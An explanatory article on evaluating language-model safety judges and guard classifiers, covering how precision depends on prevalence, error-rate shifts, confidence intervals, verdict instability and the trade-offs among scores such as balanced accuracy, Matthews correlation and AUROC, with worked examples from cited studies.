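Kang and colleagues also report that guard models on average produce more misses than false alarms. On social-media texts, where safe and unsafe items were equally common, average precision was 0.70 and average recall was 0.48. The average recall is low partly because several models flagged almost nothing. WildGuard had a recall of 0.85 to 0.88 on the same texts, and its F1 scores imply a precision of only about 0.64 to 0.69, so it produced more false alarms than misses.

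*Who Judges the Judges?* reports recall, false positive rate, precision, accuracy and F1 in one table for its guard models, tested on 35,508 responses. WildGuard has the lowest false positive rate, at 3.1%, and the highest precision, but that precision is only 0.65. About a third of its flags are wrong even though it flags only a small share of safe responses, because safe responses greatly outnumber the unsafe ones it catches.

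## Why does the same judge's precision change from one dataset to the next?

A judge's precision can change between datasets because the share of harmful items differs, because the judge makes errors at different rates on the new items, or by chance when the judge flags few items. Precision alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a tester also needs the judge's sensitivity, its false positive rate (1 minus specificity) and the number of flagged items in each dataset.

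### A different share of harmful items

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives precision in terms of sensitivity (Se), the false positive rate (FPR) and prevalence (p).

1. The judge flags a share Se of the harmful items, so true positives make up Se × p of all items.
2. It also flags a share FPR of the safe items, so false positives make up FPR × (1 − p) of all items.
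3. Precision is the true positives divided by everything flagged:

**precision of "harmful" = Se × p / (Se × p + FPR × (1 − p))**

The same steps for the other label give:

**precision of "safe" = (1 − FPR) × (1 − p) / ((1 − FPR) × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p)**

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language models as monitors, uses the first formula to estimate precision at the prevalence a tester expects in deployment.

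The HarmBench classifier in Gao's comparison of four jailbreak judges had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a false positive rate of 0.16. The next table keeps both fixed and changes the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision of "harmful" | Precision of "safe" | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.3% (Gao's data) | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.997 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
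| 1% | 0.06 | over 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.05% | 0.003 | over 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

At a prevalence of 1%, 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The classifier catches nearly all of them, but it also flags about 158 of the 990 safe responses, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. Its macro-F1 of 0.51 is barely above the 0.50 of a judge that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence because it averages the two classes' recalls, and each recall is calculated within one class.

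The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a random item is harmful, multiplied by Se / FPR. For this classifier the multiplier is 6.1 on any dataset, so more than half of its flags are wrong when prevalence is below 14%.

Prevalence in real chatbot traffic can be far lower than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly, because small differences in measurement can greatly change the count of such rare events. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in roughly one conversation in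 1,300, or 0.08%.

The last row of the table uses OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, at which only about one flag in 330 would be right. The HarmBench classifier was not designed to detect suicidal messages, so this row only illustrates the arithmetic. For half the flags to be right at this prevalence, a detector with the same sensitivity could raise only about one false alarm per 2,000 safe messages. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

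Lowering the false positive rate improves precision as much as raising prevalence does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attempts at deception and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks, and 8.3% when 0.1% are. If attacks stay at 0.1%, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%. Running the check only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions, also raises precision.

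*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests the formula on real data. It applies one detector to three pools of data linked to US economic announcements, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of items were positive. Precision was 1.00 in the first pool, as it would be for any detector, because there were no negative items to flag wrongly. It was 0.91 in the second pool and 0.183 in the third, where Bayes' rule predicted 0.177. The average of the first two, 0.955, would have been far too high an estimate for the third. The detector wrongly flags 36% of negative items, but the first two pools contained too few negatives for this to lower precision much.

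The Polish dataset Gadzi Język comes close to that extreme, with 97% of its texts labeled "crime". Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) point out in *Baszta* that a classifier that flags only crime, and does so in every text, scores 0.91 on micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all categories. Its precision for crime would be 0.97.

Precision is very different on random traffic. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents another Polish safety classifier, compares it with other guard models on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. The counts below are calculated from the share of prompts each model flagged and its precision.

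| Guard model | Prompts flagged | Flags that were right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 0.78 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 0.11 |

All three models made almost the same number of correct flags, so the differences in precision come from false alarms. The correct flags may not be on the same prompts, because annotators checked each model against its own list of forbidden content. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged around 18% of the harmless prompts. If its sensitivity were 0.90, for example, that false positive rate would give it a precision of 0.84 on a test set that is half harmful, which would hide the fact that most of its flags on real traffic are wrong.

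### Different error rates

Collot and colleagues recommend evaluating a judge by sensitivity and specificity because both remain stable across datasets with different class ratios. This is true if the datasets differ only in how many harmful and safe items they contain, but not if the items themselves are different. For example, a judge that catches 99% of blatant harm and 50% of subtle harm has a sensitivity of 0.94 if one harmful item in ten is subtle, and 0.75 if half of them are.

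Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) changed the style of responses while keeping their content and the prevalence constant. They took 50 harmful and 50 safe responses from a larger set with human labels, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a news report and a story. Human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases. Four judges classified every version. The story style had the largest effect. The counts can be calculated from the published error rates.

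| Judge (original → story) | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision of "harmful" | Precision of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.89 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.64 → 0.58 |

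The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate tripled from 0.12 to 0.36, but its precision for "harmful" rose slightly, so someone monitoring only that precision would have missed the increase. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 each lost two points of accuracy, but WildGuard became more lenient and Llama Guard 3 became stricter. The news style also doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 to 12, while bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

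Each class has only 50 items, and some of these changes are small. WildGuard's shift towards leniency amounts to five more missed responses, which could be chance. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are much harder to explain by chance.

Eiras and colleagues drew equal numbers of harmful and safe responses from a larger set of 110 harmful and 190 safe ones. The HarmBench classifier's precision on the balanced sample was 0.80. With the same error rates, its precision at the original ratio would be 0.70, because harmful responses were less prevalent there.

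### Separating prevalence from error rates

When both prevalence and error rates differ between datasets, a tester can separate their effects by recalculating precision at a common prevalence. Islam and colleagues report enough figures to do this for their guard model, ARBITER. They trained one version on WildGuardMix and tested it on several sets of prompts, including XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words (such as "killing" a computer process).

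For three of the test sets, the prevalence follows from solving Bayes' rule for p:

p / (1 − p) = precision / (1 − precision) × FPR / Se

The last column shows what precision would be if 44% of the prompts in every set were unsafe, as in WildGuardMix.

| Test set | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision of "unsafe" | Precision at 44% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
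| XSTest | 44% | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 54% | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

ARBITER's precision is lowest on ToxicChat, but only because unsafe prompts are rare there. Its error rates are about the same as on WildGuardMix, and the gap in precision disappears at equal prevalence. On AEGIS2.0, the model behaves differently. It flags 38% of the safe prompts, but precision falls less than it otherwise would because unsafe prompts are common in that dataset.

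A likely explanation is that prompts in WildGuardMix and AEGIS2.0 were labeled safe or unsafe by different standards, and ARBITER learned the WildGuardMix standard. Islam and colleagues did not test this. Alarming words are probably not the reason, since ARBITER wrongly flags only 5% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The safe prompts in AEGIS2.0 can also be recognized as safe, since the version of ARBITER trained on that dataset wrongly flags just 13% of them.

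Changes in prevalence and error rates can also offset each other, leaving precision almost unchanged. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.83 in Gao's test, where 45% of the responses were harmful, and 0.82 in the test by Wan and colleagues, where under 5% were. With its error rates from Gao's test, its precision in the second test would have been 0.23. Its precision stayed high because its false positive rate fell from 16% to 0.6%. The rate probably fell because most of the safe responses in the second test were plain refusals.

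The same example shows why a calculation for real traffic may be too pessimistic. Test sets often contain safe items chosen because they look harmful, and a judge will usually raise fewer false alarms on everyday conversations. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* therefore recommends measuring false alarms on harmless traffic from the intended deployment, or adjusting the measured rate to match that traffic.

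Without labels for the new data, a tester can still roughly check whether a judge's error rates have changed. If the judge does better than guessing, its flag rate must lie between its false positive rate and its sensitivity, apart from sampling error. The HarmBench classifier flagged only 3.2% of the responses in the second test, which would be impossible if it still wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. But a flag rate inside the range does not prove that the error rates are unchanged.

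### A threshold that no longer fits

Error rates can change even when the texts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrail probes, which are simple classifiers that score a prompt from a language model's internal activations and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated release without changing the probe or the threshold.

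The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) never changed by more than 0.0058. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it depends only on how the prompts are ranked. If an update raises all scores equally, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

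In the comparison where the false positive rate rose most, the probe's sensitivity also rose, from 0.40 to 0.79. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would still fall from 0.28 to 0.05. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 instead cut the false positive rate to about a twentieth of its earlier value and halved sensitivity, from 0.74 to 0.37.

Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without any new labels. These results are for probes, and a judge that answers in words has no explicit threshold to reset. But the judge's provider may also update its model, so error rates measured on the old version may not apply to the new one.

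A threshold can also be wrong from the start if the data used to set it had an unusual prevalence. Górski and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on Gadzi Język made their classifier flag crime in every safe text. The dataset contains almost no safe texts, so false alarms had little effect on the tuning. Setting the thresholds on more balanced data solved this, but the classifier then missed more of the harmful prompts in Gadzi Język.

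### Too few flagged items

A judge may flag too few items for a reliable estimate of precision, even in a large test set. All four judges in Gao's comparison evaluated the same 596 responses, but Qwen2.5-3B flagged only 18 of them.

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For 16 correct flags out of 18, it runs from 0.74 to 1.03, but precision can't exceed 1. If all 18 flags had been correct, the interval would have had zero width.

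The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true precision that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning at most 1.96 standard errors away. The standard error is calculated from the supposed true precision instead of the observed one. With k correct flags out of n and z = 1.96, the limits are:

(k/n + z²/(2n) ± z × √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 correct flags out of 18, this gives a range of 0.67 to 0.97. If the true precision were at the lower limit, 0.67, the standard error for 18 flags would be 0.11, and 1.96 times that is 0.22. The observed precision of 0.89 is 0.22 above 0.67, which puts it at the edge of the range that chance would produce about 95% of the time.

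| Judge | Label | Correct / all with this label | Precision | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | "harmful" | 16 / 18 | 0.89 | 0.67–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "harmful" | 47 / 50 | 0.94 | 0.84–0.98 |
| HarmBench classifier | "harmful" | 263 / 315 | 0.83 | 0.79–0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | "safe" | 324 / 578 | 0.56 | 0.52–0.60 |

Qwen2.5-3B appears to have higher precision for "harmful" than the HarmBench classifier, but its interval contains the classifier's entire interval. Its precision for "safe" is much more certain because it gave that label 578 times. When a judge rarely uses one of its two labels, its precision for that label is poorly measured, even though its precision for the other is well measured.

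Even a large test set leaves precision uncertain when flags are rare. Bielik Guard was tested on 3,000 prompts, but its precision of 0.78 comes from only 85 flags and has an interval of 0.68 to 0.85. A tester needs roughly 250 flagged items to estimate a precision of 0.80 to within about five points. At Bielik Guard's flag rate of 2.83%, that would take almost 9,000 prompts.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports Wilson intervals for the accuracy of judges that compare two answers. On one set of 419 pairs, the best judge had an accuracy of 0.900, with an interval of 0.868 to 0.925. The same test would give a wider interval for the precision of a rare verdict, because precision is calculated only from the items that received that verdict, while accuracy can use all the items.

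A Wilson interval accounts only for random variation in which items were sampled, not for changes in prevalence or in the kind of text. It is also too narrow if the items are not independent, for example when a test includes many responses to the same prompt.

### Different answers on a second run

A judge may also give a different verdict when given the same item again. Much of this variation comes from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts on repeated questions from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions. The remaining changes probably come from tiny rounding differences and the way a provider's servers batch requests,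 neither of which a user can control.

The effect on precision is greatest for the rarer label. Suppose each of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts had a 1% chance of changing on a second run. Its accuracy would stay almost the same, but about six of the 578 "safe" verdicts would become "harmful", and the first run had only 18 "harmful" verdicts. More than half of these new verdicts would be wrong, so precision on "harmful" would fall from 0.89 to about 0.78. In practice, verdicts on borderline items are more likely to change, so the size of the effect would depend on how many such items the test contains.

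*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a judge at least five times before publishing its results, even with a fixed model version and a temperature of 0. It suggests reporting both the share of items on which the verdict ever changed and how often it changed on those items. If a judge calls an item "harmful" with probability q, two runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% at q = 0.9 and peaks at 50% at q = 0.5.

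Repeated runs measure consistency, but a judge that labels everything "safe" is consistent and still wrong about every unsafe item. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found less extreme cases among 21 judges that chose the better of two answers. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without a position bias should pick the first answer about half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, yet their rates of picking the first answer were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%. A judge that leans towards "yes" or "no" could repeat its errors just as reliably.

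Taking a majority vote over several runs does little to correct such errors. Yang and colleagues sampled verdicts repeatedly from the same judge and measured how strongly the errors were correlated, where 1 means that the votes on any item are either all right or all wrong. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Estimates of the majority vote's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but only 0.8 points when they accounted for the correlation.

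## Would a different single score solve the problem?

No single score would solve the problem, because the right measure depends on how the verdicts will be used. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' recalls, is a strong choice when a team compares how often different models break a rule. But a judge that flags too much and one that flags too little can have the same balanced accuracy, and the same is true of the other popular scores.

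### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues set three requirements for a score used to choose the judge that will compare several models. The score should not change with the share of violations in the test set, should not depend on which class is called "positive", and should count errors on both classes, because both kinds of error distort the measured rates. The F1 of a single class meets none of these requirements, and macro-F1 fails the first. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, meets all three. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read.

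Their main argument is about how a judge's errors change the measured difference between two models. If a share x of a model's responses breaks the rule, the judge's flag rate is Se × x + FPR × (1 − x), or FPR + (Se − FPR) × x. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels the leading FPR, so the measured difference is the true difference times Se − FPR, which is J. In the earlier example of a model with and without its defences, the judge's J was 0.85, so a true difference of 85 percentage points shrank to about 72.

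The paper's first case compares judges A and B, from the earlier exercise in recovering a confusion matrix, on 1,000 items that include 83 violations. The comparison omits the precision of "no violation" and the consequences of errors, but readers can calculate that precision from the paper's counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught / missed | 63 / 20 | 47 / 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
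| Accuracy | 0.85 | **0.90** |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | **0.71** |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.81** | 0.75 |
| Recall of "violation" | **0.76** | 0.57 |
| Precision of "violation" | 0.32 | **0.41** |
| Precision of "no violation" | **0.975** | 0.959 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy and macro-F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Judge A preserves 61% of a true difference between models, compared with 49% for B.

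Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Each judge scored 200 responses from each of five models, whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Four scores, calculated on a separate set of 800 labelled items, then each picked a judge. (The paper's appendix gives 2,000 for both sample sizes.)

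| Score used to choose | Best judge chosen | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy performed best, and it also had the smallest loss when the researchers varied the prevalence and the sample sizes. But they drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so about half the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The results therefore partly reflect how well a score avoids judges that nobody would consider using. The simulation also left out the Matthews correlation, the main alternative to balanced accuracy.

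### The case for the Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the verdicts and the reference labels, with both written as 0 or 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0. With p for the prevalence and f for the flag rate, it can be written in terms of J:

**Matthews correlation = J × √(p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)))**

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) recommends the MCC as the default score because it is close to 1 only if both classes have high recall and high precision. A high balanced accuracy guarantees high values for only three of these four measures. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier correctly labels 90% of each class in a set of 100,000 positive and 10 negative items. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but its MCC is 0.03 because only 9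 of its 10,009 negative verdicts are correct.

A low Matthews correlation is harder to interpret. In another example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels 100 of 101 positive items and 95% of 99,900 negative ones. Its J of 0.94 shows that it is far better than guessing, but its Matthews correlation is 0.14 because positives are so rare. They therefore advise against comparing Matthews correlations from datasets with different prevalence, and prefer J for that purpose.

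The Matthews correlation also matters for comparing models, the task for which Collot and colleagues recommend J. A judge can shrink the measured difference between two models without making it harder to detect, because the random variation in the measured rates may shrink too. The calculation below assumes that the two models have similar violation rates and that the judge scores n responses from each.

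1. A perfect judge would measure the true difference d, with a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p) / n).
2. The actual judge measures J × d, with a standard error of about √(2f(1 − f) / n).
3. Dividing each difference by its standard error shows how clearly it stands out from chance. The actual judge's result is the perfect judge's result times J × √(p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f))), which is the Matthews correlation.

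To detect a small difference equally well, a judge therefore needs 1 / (Matthews correlation)² times as many responses as a perfect judge. The correlation is 0.427 for judge A and 0.423 for judge B, so both need about 5.5 times as many. Judge A preserves more of the difference, but its many false alarms add enough noise to cancel the advantage. If the models broke the rule about 30% of the time, judge B would need over a fifth more responses than A, but if they broke it 1% of the time, A would need about a tenth more than B.

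In the second case that Collot and colleagues present, selecting by balanced accuracy gives the worse judge. The 1,000 items include 200 violations. Judge A catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while judge B catches 40 and raises none. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 against 0.60. But near that prevalence, A needs about eight times as many responses as a perfect judge, while B needs only six times as many.

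A low J is still a bad sign. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests a method that uses an imperfect judge to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. As the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.70 and J fell from 0.90 to 0.25, the method became less likely to certify a model that met the limit. At a J of 0.45, the method was already no better than the direct test it was meant to improve on. The Matthews correlation also falls in such an experiment, so these results don't favour either score.

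### Seven scores for three judges

The even, over-flagging and under-flagging judges from the earlier example each made 200 errors on 500 harmful and 500 safe responses. The next table adds the other candidate scores.

| Score | Over-flagging | Even | Under-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
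| Macro-F1, average of the two F1 scores | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Macro-F1, second formula | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average of the two precisions | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean of the two recalls | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| *Precision of "harmful"* | *0.71* | *0.80* | *1.00* |
| *Precision of "safe"* | *1.00* | *0.80* | *0.71* |

Chicco and colleagues explain J with students who copy some correct answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. J equals the share they copied, however often they guess "yes". All three judges have a J of 0.60, so each behaves like a student who copied 60% of the answers. J doesn't show how they guess the other 40%, where the over-flagging judge always says "harmful", the under-flagging judge always says "safe" and the even judge picks either with equal probability.

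Cohen's kappa differs from Scott's pi only in its chance agreement, which is p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f). This is the share of verdicts that would match the labels if the two were unrelated. When half the items are harmful, chance agreement is 0.5 whatever the flag rate, so kappa depends only on accuracy. Otherwise, kappa also changes with prevalence. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) keeps sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, and shows that kappa drops from 0.70 to 0.01 as prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%.

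Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. Developers still use kappa to select judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) accepts a language model as "human-like" if its average kappa with human raters is close to the 0.801 that humans reach with each other. The models that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816, but these scores don't show whether any of the models favours one answer.

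Both lopsided judges have a higher Matthews correlation than the even one. Powers shows that the Matthews correlation equals J only when the flag rate matches the prevalence, and on balanced data any mismatch raises it above J. This difference can be useful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) studies designs that combine a few human labels with many from a judge, and finds that the benefit depends on the squared correlation between the human and judge labels. It recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes the human sample about 1.5 times as effective. The lopsided judges reach 0.43, while the even one reaches only 0.36.

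The usual macro-F1 formula averages the F1 scores of the classes, while a second formula averages precision and recall across classes before combining them. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* proves that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The difference can be large. If a classifier gets 100 items of each class right and makes 10,000 errors, all of which put items of one class in the other, the usual formula gives 0.02 and the second gives 0.50. If the errors are split evenly between the two classes, both formulas give 0.02. Opitz quotes a competition team that trained its system without knowing that the organizers used the second formula.

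Every score in the upper part of the table gives the two lopsided judges the same value, because the judges are mirror images and swapping the labels doesn't change these scores. A score with the label symmetry that Collot and colleagues require therefore can't distinguish over-flagging from under-flagging on balanced data. Some of the scores change when a judge is lopsided, and the geometric mean of the recalls penalizes it, but none shows which label to distrust.

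### What AUROC adds

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful items flagged against the share of safe items flagged at every possible threshold. It depends only on how a judge ranks the items, and it requires a score for each item rather than just a verdict.

AUROC separates a badly set threshold from a poor ability to tell the two classes apart, problems that a single confusion matrix mixes together. If a judge has a high AUROC but makes many false alarms, a higher threshold may fix them. If its AUROC is near 0.5, moving the threshold will mostly trade one kind of error for the other.

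AUROC is the same for every threshold, so it can't describe the verdicts at the threshold in use. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test with 2,000 items, 10% of them positive, and applied five thresholds to the same scores. Balanced accuracy can be calculated from their other figures.

| How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Precision of "positive" |
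|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch at least 95% of positives | 0.280 | 0.950 | 0.807 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Lowest cost, a miss costing 20 false alarms | 0.353 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Highest J | 0.415 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Default | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 0.780 | 0.963 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Precision doubles between the first row and the last, while AUROC stays the same and balanced accuracy moves by less than 0.03.

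Two judges with the same AUROC can also differ at the thresholds that matter. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows two ROC curves with equal areas, where one classifier can catch 80% of positive items with a false positive rate below 10% and the other only 50%. AUROC hides this difference because it averages sensitivity over all false positive rates with equal weight, as *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) points out, so it includes rates that no user would accept.

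The model with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two models that predict delays, with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.747. For a team that can review 5,000 cases a month, the first would find 562 delays and the second 603. At 20,000 cases a month, the first would find 1,351 and the second 1,287.

Calculating an AUROC for a judge that only writes "yes" or "no" takes extra work. Yoon and colleagues obtained one by having models compare items in pairs. On claims from clinical trials, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o mini had similar AUROCs, 0.85 and 0.88, but their verdicts on individual claims differed widely. Llama's precision for "supported" was 0.34 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.66, and the published scores imply that Llama accepted about 68% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini. Comparing two items is a different task from judging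 one, so an AUROC based on paired comparisons is an even weaker guide to the verdicts than usual.

A good AUROC helps only if users adjust the threshold. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for South-East Asian languages, the guard models ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 at a threshold near 0.1, although developers commonly use 0.5. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model prompted for the same task, flagged too much at almost any threshold.

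### What a score can promise

Opitz compares scores by five properties. In plain words, they are the rows of this table.

| Property | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1, second formula | Kappa and Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right verdict never lowers the score and a wrong one never raises it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It matters which class a verdict concerns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
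| The score is an average of one score per class | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Class sizes don't matter if the error rates within each class stay the same | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guessing can't score above a known limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Balanced accuracy is the only one of these scores with all five properties. The "no" in the first row for kappa and the Matthews correlation matters little for yes-or-no judges. Opitz's analysis covers any number of classes, but it follows from the formulas for two classes that an error never raises the Matthews correlation and can raise kappa only for a judge that is worse than guessing.

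None of the five properties requires a classifier to treat the classes evenly. Opitz gives an example from a competition to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, which ranked systems by average recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 0.88, 0.51 and 0.65. The fifth-place system had much more even recalls of 0.70, 0.64 and 0.67 and the highest accuracy of the top eight, but its average recall was 0.01 lower.

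Researchers seldom explain their choice of score. Of the 42 competition papers that Opitz examined, 31 gave no argument or only a stock phrase such as "As is standard", six gave a weak argument, for instance that the labels were imbalanced, and five gave a sensible one. Opitz declines to name a best score and instead suggests comparing the class sizes in the test with those expected in use.

### Choosing by purpose

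*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) measures a judge differently for two uses. For filtering content, it measures how often the judge and human raters agree on whether to allow or suppress an output. For estimating how common a property is, it uses the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate. This is a better start than one score for everything, but both measures can still hide lopsided errors. The agreement measure counts misses and false alarms alike, and the difference in rates is zero whenever there are equal numbers of each.

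For comparing rates between models, J shows how much a judge shrinks the differences, and the Matthews correlation at the expected prevalence shows how many responses are needed. Both assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's responses. Collot and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when a judge favours its own outputs or those of related models, and choosing a different score does not fix this.

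A team that acts on flags needs to know the precision of the "harmful" label at the prevalence it expects in use. Baygin and colleagues also recommend this measure whenever false alarms have serious consequences. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision. In their first case, judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, but 68% of its flags are wrong, compared with 59% of judge B's.

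A team that releases every item the judge labels "safe" depends on the precision of that label, and A is the better judge for this purpose. Among 1,000 items that A labels "safe", about 25 are violations, compared with 41 for B.

If both errors matter and a team can say how much worse one is than the other, it can weight the errors accordingly and add them up to get an expected cost. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues that expected cost is a better measure than the Matthews correlation. When misses and false alarms have equal weight, expected cost ranks judges as accuracy does. With unequal weights, it can separate an over-flagging judge from an under-flagging one because it no longer treats the labels alike. In the first case, judge A makes 64 more false alarms than B and 16 fewer misses. B therefore has the lower expected cost if a miss is less than four times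 as bad as a false alarm, and A does if a miss is more than four times as bad.

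## Can a measured rate be corrected for the judge's errors?

Testers can correct a measured rate if people label a sample of items, because those labels show how often the judge misses harm and how often it raises false alarms. The judge must also make errors at the same rates on the items being measured as on the labeled sample. If it doesn't, the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the raw one, and its confidence interval won't account for this error.

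### Reversing the errors

The correction starts from the equation that links a judge's flag rate to the true share of harmful items, x:

flag rate = false positive rate + J × x

J is Youden's J, or sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives:

**estimated true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / J**

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. The false positive rate is the flag rate the judge would have if every item were safe. J is how much the flag rate would rise if every item were harmful instead. The estimator therefore measures how far the observed flag rate is above the false positive rate, as a fraction of J.

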